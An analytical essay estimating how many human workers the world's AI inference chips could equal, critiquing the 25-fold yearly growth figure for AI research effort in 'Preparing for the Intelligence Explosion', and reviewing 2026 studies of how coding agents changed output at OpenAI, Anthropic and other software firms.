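AI 2027 forecasts that at the end of 2027 a leading AI company could run 600,000 copies of its best model for research, each producing 430 tokens, or about 320 words, a second. Those figures come from its detailed table; its summary gives 1 million copies at 500 words a second, which would be 2.6 times as much text. Based on the table and Epoch AI's figure for human thinking speed, the copies would produce as much text as 31 million people thinking around the clock. AI 2027 expects running them to take 6% of the company's computing, or about 1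 million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips designed for inference.

These estimates are easier to compare when each one gives the hours of human work that an H100-equivalent does in an hour:

| Estimate | Basis of conversion | Hours of human work per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Brain method, OpenAI's chips | 10^15 FLOP/s per brain | 0.24 |
| 01.me | 100 tokens a second | 1.9 |
| Milkweed | Cost of METR's tasks | 2 |
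| Epoch AI, combined median | METR's tasks and thinking speed | 4.9 |
| AI 2027, end of 2027 | Thinking speed | 31 |
| Epoch AI, thinking speed only | Thinking speed | 55 |

Most of the disagreement is therefore about how many tokens are equivalent to a person's work. The agreement between Milkweed and Epoch AI is only moderate evidence for a value of 2 to 5, because both rely on METR's tests.

Still, 2 to 5 hours is a reasonable basis for a rough worldwide estimate. If 44% of the 42 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2026 ran inference, the same share as at OpenAI in 2025, they could do the work of 150 to 400 million full-time employees on suitable tasks. This estimate is generous, because some of those chips were still waiting for installation and many others ran recommender systems.

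### What a token is worth

Companies' published token volumes can make AI labour look far larger than it is. Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch cites an estimate that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. At 240,000 tokens per working day, that would equal 1.8 billion digital workers, more than all the people paid for mental work.

Most of those tokens are text the models read. The next table counts only the text they write, using Epoch AI's assumption that models read eight tokens for each one they write at Google and 25 at Meta. It applies Google's ratio to the total for all providers.

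| Users | Tokens per day, read and written | Tokens written | Digital workers, by thinking speed | Digital workers, by METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All providers | 430 trillion | 48 trillion | 200 million | 6–60 million |
| Google's services | 104 trillion | 12 trillion | 48 million | 1.4–14 million |
| Meta's employees | 2 trillion | 0.08 trillion | 320,000 | 10,000–100,000 |

The estimate for Meta, which has 85,000 employees, depends heavily on the conversion used. Converting by thinking speed gives almost four digital workers per employee, which seems too high because staff would surely have noticed that much extra help. Converting by METR's tasks gives between an eighth of a digital worker and slightly more than one per employee.

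Agents make the problem worse because they keep rereading their own earlier work. By August, the seven-day average at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, was 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. More than 85% of the agents' tokens were text the system had already processed and stored, so at most 1.1 trillion were new.

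The amount of human work a written token represents depends on the task. GPT-5 needs unusually few tokens for translation, but an agent working through menus and forms on a screen is much less efficient. A post on 01.me cites research in which agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The post also claims that a digital employee can produce 10 to 100 times as much code and text as a person, but gives no measurements. If the claim were true, the post's estimate of 6.8 million workers would rise to between 68 million and 680 million.

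### Working hours and speed

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI accounts for an eight-hour workday but not for weekends. OpenAI's chips produce tokens seven days a week, so chips that do the daily work of 7 million people could replace nearly 10 million people who work five days a week. Running the chips overnight is useful only if some work can wait until then, because spare capacity at night doesn't help customers who want answers during the day.

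Speed is harder to account for, because a company can run many slow copies of a model or a few fast ones, and the fast ones produce less in total. AI 2027 estimates this tradeoff for a model with 10 trillion parameters running on a thousand of the inference chips forecast for 2027. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each if their memory held as many copies as possible, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each if the copies were spread thinly across the chips for speed.

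Each fast copy is 30 times as quick, but total output falls from 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. The slow copies are clearly better for sorting a million insurance claims, but a long proof, in which each step depends on the one before, may need a fast copy. The two arrangements use the same chips, yet dividing their output by a worker's daily tokens gives worker counts that differ by a factor of fifteen.

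### Memory

A chip's FLOP/s can be a poor guide to how many workers it can replace, because the chip may spend time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI examined this for Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion parameters, running on racks of 72 Nvidia chips. For every token, the rack has to read the whole model from memory, about 500 gigabytes. One read can serve all current users, but the rack also has to read a separate stored record of each user's text so far.

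With 8,000 tokens of text, the record is less than 0.3 gigabytes per user, so the rack can serve hundreds of people with little extra reading. With 128,000 tokens, the record is about 4 gigabytes per user, and reading the records of 120 users takes as long as reading the model.

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Kimi K2.6 could generate on all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. The last column shows the daily total divided by the 800,000 to 8 million tokens from METR's tasks.

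| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 220 million–2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 65–650 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 5–54 million |

With the same chips and model, the length of the text changes the estimate by a factor of 40. Agents usually work with long texts, so the last row is the closest to an employee's work. Its estimate is probably too low, because the calculation assumes the model processes all 128,000 tokens afresh for each request. An agent that reuses stored text skips most of that processing, though the stored text still takes up memory.

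Counting in H100-equivalents understates the capacity of newer chips, which have much faster memory. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that accounts for memory. On this index, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, an older chip that counts as one H100-equivalent. In Epoch AI's sales data, a chip of the GB300's generation counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

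Even the factor of eight is uncertain. In the benchmark that Wccftech reported, the GB300 ran 41 times as many agents as the H200. But when Epoch AI checked its index against a real model, the GB300 produced about half as much as the index predicted. This uncertainty alone can easily make an estimate of AI labour from chip numbers several times too high or too low.

### Only the tasks AI can do

All the estimates based on METR's tests cover only tasks that models completed. This makes the number of tokens per task look lower than it is, because a model is likely to be efficient at things it does well. The estimates also leave out the tokens used in failed attempts. If a model succeeds in half its attempts and a failed one uses as many tokens as a successful one, each completed task takes twice as many tokens, and the number of digital workers halves.

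AI can save an employer money even if it fails several times before succeeding, provided someone can cheaply tell which attempt worked. An hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 when a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 does.

A larger difficulty is that jobs contain tasks no model can yet do. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

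The number of suitable tasks can therefore limit AI labour before the number of chips does. Suppose AI could do a tenth of the work of the world's 1 billion knowledge workers. A hundred million digital workers could do that share, and today's chips could already support roughly 150 to 400 million worldwide. More chips would then add no useful labour until models could do more of the work or employers found uses for AI labour that they had never paid people for.

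## How fast machine work is growing relative to human research

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that each year the number of AI systems of a given ability that the world could run grows about 25-fold, while the number of human researchers grows by at most 4%. If both trends continue until AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort will then grow far faster than it does now.

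They get the 25 by multiplying two growth rates:

growth in AI population = growth in inference computing × growth in efficiency = 2.5 × 10 = 25

*Efficiency* means the number of copies of a model with a given ability that the same hardware can run. Treating the result as growth in AI research effort assumes that developers use all their progress in training to provide existing abilities with less computing, that research gets a constant share of inference computing, and that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research.

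### Where the 2.5 and the 10 come from

The hardware figure is based on Epoch AI's older count of Nvidia chips, whose total computing capacity grew about 2.3-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the split between training and inference stays the same, so inference computing grows at that rate too. As a check, they note that AI companies' revenue was growing two- to threefold a year and that a dollar bought 35% more computing each year, which suggests growth of about 2.7-fold a year. The hardware figure matches the growth in chip sales that Epoch AI has measured since 2024.

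The efficiency figure comes from prices. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022. By March 2025, Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, cost about $0.04 and scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects (73.0 against 64.8). This is a 500-fold fall in under three years, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round to tenfold a year. Over those 28 months, the rate is nearer 15-fold a year. Llama 3.1 8B already cost about $0.065 in September 2024, and the fall up to that date is 23-fold a year. One pair of models is too little evidence to establish the rate to within a factor of two.

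They also argue from theory that the cost of running a model of a given ability should fall about tenfold a year. The computing used to train leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Combined, the two trends increase what they call effective training compute more than tenfold a year. The argument assumes that each doubling of effective training compute lets a developer halve the cost of running a model of the same ability.

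A footnote in the same paper undermines this argument. Developers usually scale a model's size and its training data together, so a model half the size takes only a quarter of the training compute. By the footnote's estimate, halving the compute needed to run a language model therefore takes four times as much effective training compute. A tenfold rise in effective training compute would then cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of only 3.2 (the square root of 10), and the AI population would grow about 8-fold a year. The footnote also cites a study of a simple board game in which the trade-off was close to one for one, but an AI that does research would probably be much more like a language model than a board game program.

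MacAskill and Moorhouse think their estimate of 25-fold growth a year is more likely too low than too high, because developers could make models smarter instead of cheaper, and presumably would when that was more profitable. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention that improvements after the main training, such as better prompting and the use of tools, could add a threefold yearly gain, raising the growth rate to 75-fold. The threefold figure is an informal estimate by Anthropic, and multiplying a rate derived from prices by it seems to count some progress twice, because the 500-fold fall in price already includes the effect of whatever helped a small model beat GPT-3.5's score, including better methods after the main training.

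### What "500 times faster" means

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI cognitive labour is growing "more than 500x faster" than human cognitive labour, and elsewhere put the ratio at 600. The ratio is 600 if AI labour grows to 25 times its size, an increase of 2,400%, while human labour grows by 4%.

This ratio of percentage growth rates depends on the period chosen. In one month, the same trends give 31% growth for AI and 0.33% for human researchers, a ratio of 94. Over ten years, they give a ratio of about 200 trillion. Logarithms avoid the problem:

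ln 25 ÷ ln 1.04 = 82

AI research effort would double every 2.6 months and human research effort every 17.7 years, so AI research effort would grow about 80 times as fast.

They claim that total research effort would still grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, but this depends on how the slowdown is measured. If the 2,400% annual growth rate is divided by 100, AI effort grows 24% a year, much faster than the 4% for human effort. If each doubling instead takes 100 times as long, AI effort grows only 3.3% a year, slower than human effort. The claim is true only under the first measure, so it gives little reason to think their conclusion would hold in a severe slowdown.

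### When AI would match human research

MacAskill and Moorhouse define parity as the point when AI adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. They think this will probably happen within two decades and could happen well within one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse based this on how quickly AI had improved by early 2025. GPT-4 did little better than random guessing on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, but 18 months later the best models outscored experts. AI systems matched specialists on some machine-learning problems with time limits of up to about four hours. The length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, which would bring month-long tasks within reach in three to six years. GPT-4 used a million times more effective training compute than GPT-2, which was barely coherent, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected at least one more increase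 of that size before training reached its limits.

These are reasons to expect much better AI, but they don't show exactly when machine work will match human research. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks with quick feedback, whereas researchers have to choose between directions, work with other teams and wait days for experiments. In the web version, they add that such tests miss knowledge that is hard to write down, and that further scaling could bring less and less improvement. They also expect AI to match the best human researchers within "the coming decade or two" in that version, whereas the PDF says "the coming years".

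A 25-fold growth rate measures how quickly the number of systems with a fixed ability grows, so it can't fill this gap. If today's systems can't design a good experiment, running 25 times as many of them won't produce one.

Parity, as MacAskill and Moorhouse define it, could arrive before AI can do most research. Suppose AI instantly did half of every researcher's work and none of the other half. Each researcher could then finish twice as many projects, which counts as parity, but extra copies of the AI would add nothing. Their claim that AI effort keeps multiplying after parity requires AI that can do almost all of the thinking involved in research, a stronger condition that they also describe.

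The share of research that uses AI is changing quickly, contrary to the assumption of a constant share. In mathematics, the proportion of preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, though only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace would mean 4,000-fold growth in a year, so it is almost certainly a burst of adoption. Such a burst can make AI research effort grow faster than chips and efficiency do, but only until most researchers use the tools heavily.

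### The scenarios before and after parity

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't assume that current rates last. They give two scenarios for the next decade and two for the decade after parity:

| Scenario | Training computing, per year | Algorithms, per year | Inference computing, per year | AI research effort, per year | Rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rates | 4.5× | 3× | 2.5× | At least 25× | – |
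| Next decade, moderate | 2.5× | 2× | 2.5× | At least 12× | 10^11 |
| Next decade, rapid | 2.5× | 8× | 2.5× | At least 50× | 10^17 |
| After parity, conservative | No growth | 2.5× | 2× | 5× | 10^7 |
| After parity, aggressive | 2× | 5× | 2.5× | 25× | 10^14 |

In the moderate scenario, training runs grow another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as power. The rapid and aggressive scenarios add a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software and the improved systems then improve it further. This loop can fade out if each improvement contributes much less to the next. Progress keeps accelerating only if doubling research effort at least doubles software performance, many times in a row. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this a roughly even chance. The conservative scenario has no loop and assumes that power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing.

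The paper gives two inconsistent figures for the conservative scenario, in which computing stops scaling. Its table shows research effort growing about ten-million-fold (10^7) over ten years, but a later passage gives the increase as "ten billion-fold". Five-fold annual growth for ten years comes to about ten million, so "billion" is probably a slip. The discrepancy doesn't overturn the paper's argument, which requires at most a 10,000-fold increase to get a century of technological progress in a decade.

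A more serious problem is that even the conservative scenario assumes inference computing will double every year for ten years. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, spending would have to grow 54% a year, from about $1 trillion to $74 trillion, or about 70% of present world output. Spending on that scale, like 3.3-fold growth in the stock of chips, would require an economy that AI had already transformed.

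Growth is still rapid under much more pessimistic assumptions. Suppose spending on chips stays constant, so capacity grows only 30% a year, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed to run models only at the square-root rate in the footnote. AI research effort then doubles each year and rises about 1,300-fold in a decade, while the number of human researchers rises by half. This still assumes that algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year and that the models can do research.

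### Two worked examples

Suppose human research effort is 1,000 units and grows 4% a year, while AI research effort starts at 1 unit, or 0.1% of the human total:

| Year | Human effort | AI effort at 25× a year | Total | AI effort at 5× a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 1 | 1,040 | 25 | 1,065 | 5 | 1,045 |
| 2 | 1,082 | 625 | 1,707 | 25 | 1,107 |
| 3 | 1,125 | 15,625 | 16,750 | 125 | 1,250 |
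| 4 | 1,170 | 390,625 | 391,795 | 625 | 1,795 |

If machine research grows 25-fold a year, total research by people and machines rises 6% in the first year, compared with 4% from people alone. By the end of the third year, it is about 17 times its starting level. If machine research grows 5-fold a year, the total is only a quarter higher after three years and takes six years to grow 17-fold.

Nobody has measured AI's current share of research effort well enough to set the starting point, but the growth rate affects the result more. If AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, starting at 0.01% of human effort instead of 0.1% would delay it by less than nine months.

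The other example comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who imagine starting with 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts, against about ten million human researchers. AI has to grow a hundredfold, and a little more to keep up with human growth:

years to match = ln 100 ÷ (ln *g* − ln 1.04)

If the AI population grew 25-fold a year, it would become about 100 times larger in 1.4 years. At 5-fold growth, that would take 2.9 years. Matching all 8 billion living people would take about 3.5 years at the faster rate and 7 at the slower one. Even 2.9 years would give universities and governments very little time to adjust, since a doctorate often takes longer.

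### How fast prices have fallen

The tenfold efficiency gain contributes more to the 25-fold estimate than hardware does, and it is based on the falling price of a fixed level of performance. Estimates of that decline vary widely, mostly because researchers hold different things constant.

Many studies track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen benchmark score. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks over three years and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls had all happened in the most recent year and might not last. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found slower falls of 5- to 10-fold a year.

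The cost of a finished task is a better measure than the price of a token if models now use more tokens to do the same job. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports that Emberson and Roodman found in 2026 that this cost had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. They compared models at different reasoning settings and token limits. Epoch AI's figure, a 47% fall each quarter, compounds to almost the same rate. Their estimate is the best support for MacAskill and Moorhouse's tenfold figure because it accounts for models that use more reasoning. The rate varies by task, however. Gundlach and colleagues cite research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics questions and only 3.2-fold on a harder one.

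Zhu gets a much lower rate by looking at the whole market. The study uses 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a given capability changed from January 2025 to July 2026. That price fell about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%), so a dollar bought only 1.7 times as much each year. Prices didn't fall at all between January and July 2026. Other broad measures also give low rates. An OECD index that Zhu cites fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or by a factor of 2.4 a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class.

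Estimates based on the cheapest models are more relevant than market averages for counting how many AI workers the world's chips could support, because an owner of chips can run the most efficient model available. Zhu's result therefore doesn't directly refute the tenfold figure, but it is a reason for caution. Even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell more slowly than the cheapest-model studies report, and prices didn't fall in early 2026, which suggests that the rate isn't steady.

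Some benchmarks also appear to have leaked into models' training data. Zhu found signs of this in six of the nine benchmarks that one of the study's tests could check. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but under two of the study's three statistical treatments, the estimated price fell much more slowly. Studies that track the cheapest model at a given score seem especially vulnerable to leaks, because a small model that has seen the test questions looks as capable as a large one without being so.

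In the August 2026 abstract of *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu stated that buyers' cost per task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. The November revision concludes only that the data don't establish a decline. Zhu had one set of token counts, from July or August 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Emberson and Roodman's lowest costs, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

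Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, calculate that computing capacity in the United States grew over 200% a year in 2024 and 2025, and that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew over 2,000% a year, or at least 21-fold. This is close to the 25-fold estimate but adds little independent support for it, because they base the quality adjustment partly on the price of fixed performance levels.

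### From prices to numbers of AI researchers

Multiplying the full price fall by the growth in computing counts some hardware progress twice. Prices per token fall partly because chips get cheaper, and cheaper chips are also one reason why the stock of computing grows. A dollar buys about 30% more computing each year, so a tenfold price fall implies that each model needs only 7.7 times less computing (10 ÷ 1.3). The AI population would then grow about 19-fold a year. The next table makes this correction for several estimates and recalculates the time from 100,000 AI researchers to parity with ten million human ones:

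| Source of the price estimate | Yearly price fall | Yearly growth in AI population | Years to match human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on science questions | 40-fold | 77-fold | 1.1 |
| Emberson and Roodman | 13-fold | 25-fold | 1.4 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 10-fold | 19-fold | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5-fold | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| Zhu | 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 4.1 |

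Even the slowest rate would bring AI level with human researchers in about four years. The true growth rates may be somewhat lower, because prices can also fall when sellers accept smaller profits, which doesn't let a chip run any more models. Better memory, however, implies higher rates. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which suggests that 2.5-fold understates hardware progress, though some of that improvement has presumably lowered token prices already.

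### Cheaper old abilities and work at the frontier

A fall in the price of an old AI ability doesn't necessarily let the world run more systems with the newest abilities. The money that bought one GPT-3.5 assistant in 2022 could buy 500 of them in early 2025, but 500 such assistants still couldn't do the work of a good scientist. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that smarter AI would be worth far more than extra copies. Their example is a 1999 chess game in which the champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move with advice from four strong players. The game is also a reason not to count large numbers of weaker systems as a research workforce.

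Developers have used much of their progress to take on harder work, often with more computing per task. Reasoning models, for example, write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. If a new model needs as much computing per token as the old one but uses ten times as many tokens per task, the same chips can do only a tenth as many tasks. Even with 2.5 times as many chips a year later, the number of frontier workers would fall by three quarters.

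Zhu finds that new models tend to launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass, and that the average posted price of models on sale rose about 7% a year. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has dropped more than 90% since 2023, yet spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that a shortage of computing could make the best models more expensive, while ordinary users moved to smaller, quickly improving ones.

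The same distinction applies to training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, estimates that the computing needed to train a model to an existing level of capability falls about 60-fold a year, twenty times the threefold rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse use. But this estimate is for developers catching up with a level that someone has already reached. They can copy methods and perhaps learn from the leading model's answers, which the leading model's developer couldn't do.

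MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that customers who choose one new model over ten copies of an old one at the same price presumably value the new model more, so counting copies would understate the growth in useful work. This is persuasive for tasks that both models can do, but what customers will pay doesn't measure research, and no one has shown how many researchers a given gain in capability is worth.

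The 25-fold rate is most believable for the period after AI can do a researcher's job. Suppose the first 100,000 AI researchers used a tenth of the roughly 18 million H100-equivalents that may have been available for inference in September 2026, or about 18 chips each. A year later, with tenfold efficiency and 2.5 times as many chips, there could be 2.5 million AI researchers of the same ability. If developers instead switched to a better model that again needed 18 chips per copy, there would be only 250,000 AI researchers, and the growth in research effort would depend on how much better each one was.

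## Whether more machine work has meant more output

AI use in software development grew fast enough in 2026 to test the last two steps in the chain, from operations to finished tasks and from finished tasks to value. The best studies find that output has risen, but by far less than the computing used to produce it.

### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how its research staff use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. For each day of human work, the research organisation's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent per person running around the clock.

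The investor Tunguz summarises these figures as a 40-fold increase in spending on computing that bought three times the work-hours, with more than half of longer tasks still needing human help. Each number has some basis, but the first two don't mean what he implies.

The 40-fold rise is in the median researcher's daily spending, which Tunguz puts at $14 in late March. It fits the monthly doubling that Epoch AI found, but total computing may have grown much less. The median can jump when ordinary staff take up a tool, even if a few heavy users still account for much of the total.

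The figure of three is the ratio of agent time to human time in mid-August, not a growth rate. OpenAI reports that the ratio was below one before June, so agent time more than tripled relative to human time, but over a shorter period than the 40-fold rise in spending. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't measure efficiency.

Someone intervened at least once in over half of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that the agents completed successfully. Tunguz treats this as a 50% scrap rate, but the tasks succeeded, and an intervention may be a one-line correction. The figure also leaves out failures. If 70% of attempts succeeded and 45% of those needed no help, agents would have completed only 32% of attempts alone.

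OpenAI has less evidence about research output. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the computing available for experiments had grown too. Fewer researchers ask other teams for technical help, which suggests that agents solve real problems. High-level planning is still a very small part of the text agents write, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures.

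### Time horizons and reliability

METR, whose test tasks underlie several estimates of digital workers, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. The 50% horizon is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's result of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. That is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Anthropic describes this as the model working for 16 hours, but that is the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner or fail.

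Most employers need better odds than one in two, so METR also reports 80% horizons. It fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^*s*)

The exponent *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's original 2025 study, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which implies an *s* of about 0.86. With that value, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3 hours and a 95% horizon of about half an hour. The 95% figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, but the general conclusion does not: a model that can sometimes do two days' work may be dependable only for much shorter jobs.

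In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that in ordinary use, too, Claude succeeded less often at tasks that would take a person longer.

### What failure and checking cost

Estimates of the number of digital workers based on tokens or chip-hours don't subtract the time people spend checking the results. Suppose a person checks every attempt and can always tell whether it worked. Let *p* be the AI's success rate and *r* the time a check takes, as a share of the time the person would need to do the task themselves.

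If the AI retries until it succeeds, each finished task takes 1 ÷ *p* attempts on average, and the person's output is multiplied by *p* ÷ *r*. If the person does the failed tasks instead, their output is multiplied by 1 ÷ (*r* + 1 − *p*).

| AI success rate | Checking time, as a share of doing the task | Output multiplier if the AI retries | Output multiplier if the person does the failed tasks |
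|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 25% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 10% | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 6.7 |

The retry column assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A model that failed because it lacks some skill will probably fail again, so real results should usually fall between the two columns.

Neither formula includes the number of chips. Once enough agents are running to keep the reviewer busy, more agents add no output unless they succeed more often or their work becomes easier to check.

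Checking machines' work can take up much of the labor it saves. Suppose the world's chips attempt the work of 200 million people, half the attempts succeed, and checking each attempt takes a person a quarter as long as doing the work. The successful attempts replace 100 million workers, but checking occupies 50 million, so the net gain is 50 million workers. With 80% success and checks that take a tenth as long as the work, the net gain would be 140 million.

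### A company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineering productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer each month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a shared program, and merging it means accepting the changes.

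The dataset covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The main results come from the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. Their output rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 pull requests per active developer each month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI may not have caused all of that rise, so he and his colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI tools, relative to coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain at the level of use reached in April 2026. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as developers used it more.

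The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Other statistical methods give average gains of 14% to 42%, and the lowest aren't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry because the company placed no limits on AI spending and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

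Spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. At face value, each doubling of spending went with about 13% more pull requests. This somewhat understates the return, because the spending figures omit Cursor, a rival tool that developers used in 2025 but had dropped by April 2026. The extra output may still have been worth buying, since $856 a month works out to about $19 per pull request. But a forecast that assumed output would grow in proportion to AI use would have been too high by a factor of more than ten.

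The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Reviewing all this code was harder because the company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review expanded from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

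Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence that quality didn't fall. He and colleagues couldn't measure defects that take longer to appear, or how much the added code was worth to customers.

### From code to software people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a May 2026 working paper by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, measures the gains closer to the finished product. It studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code, and matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

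| Measure | Output with AI, relative to matched developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (versions offered to users) | 1.3× |

Commits therefore rose 180% and releases 30%. These are the two figures most often quoted, but they aren't quite comparable. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because such agents can't release software. Without those agents, commits rose 140%, still far more than releases.

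Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the need for human work at later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code from one stage and human effort at the next, so extra code makes up for very little missing human work.

They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps didn't get even a modest number of users. The extra apps may be poor, or users may take time to find them.

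These results bear most directly on the last link, from tasks to value, because an app nobody opens is worth very little. But Demirer and colleagues couldn't observe software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where AI may have added more value.

### Anthropic's measurements of itself

Anthropic engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, AI has more than doubled researchers' effective output. He says this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

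The condition is doubtful because lines of code rose 17-fold in Demirer and colleagues' data while releases rose 1.3-fold. Other estimates for Anthropic are also lower. In its August risk report, the company describes research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI was worth as much as having employees work 1.55 times as fast. The Decoder reports that human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied.

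In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the work in AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of it, and no area of the work was fully autonomous.

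If the 26% is a share of working time, and AI removed all human effort from that part while leaving the rest unchanged, staff would get through 1.35 times as much work. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

Anthropic measured itself, using Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its data, which could make a real difference. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, it found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample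 and the way the questions were framed.

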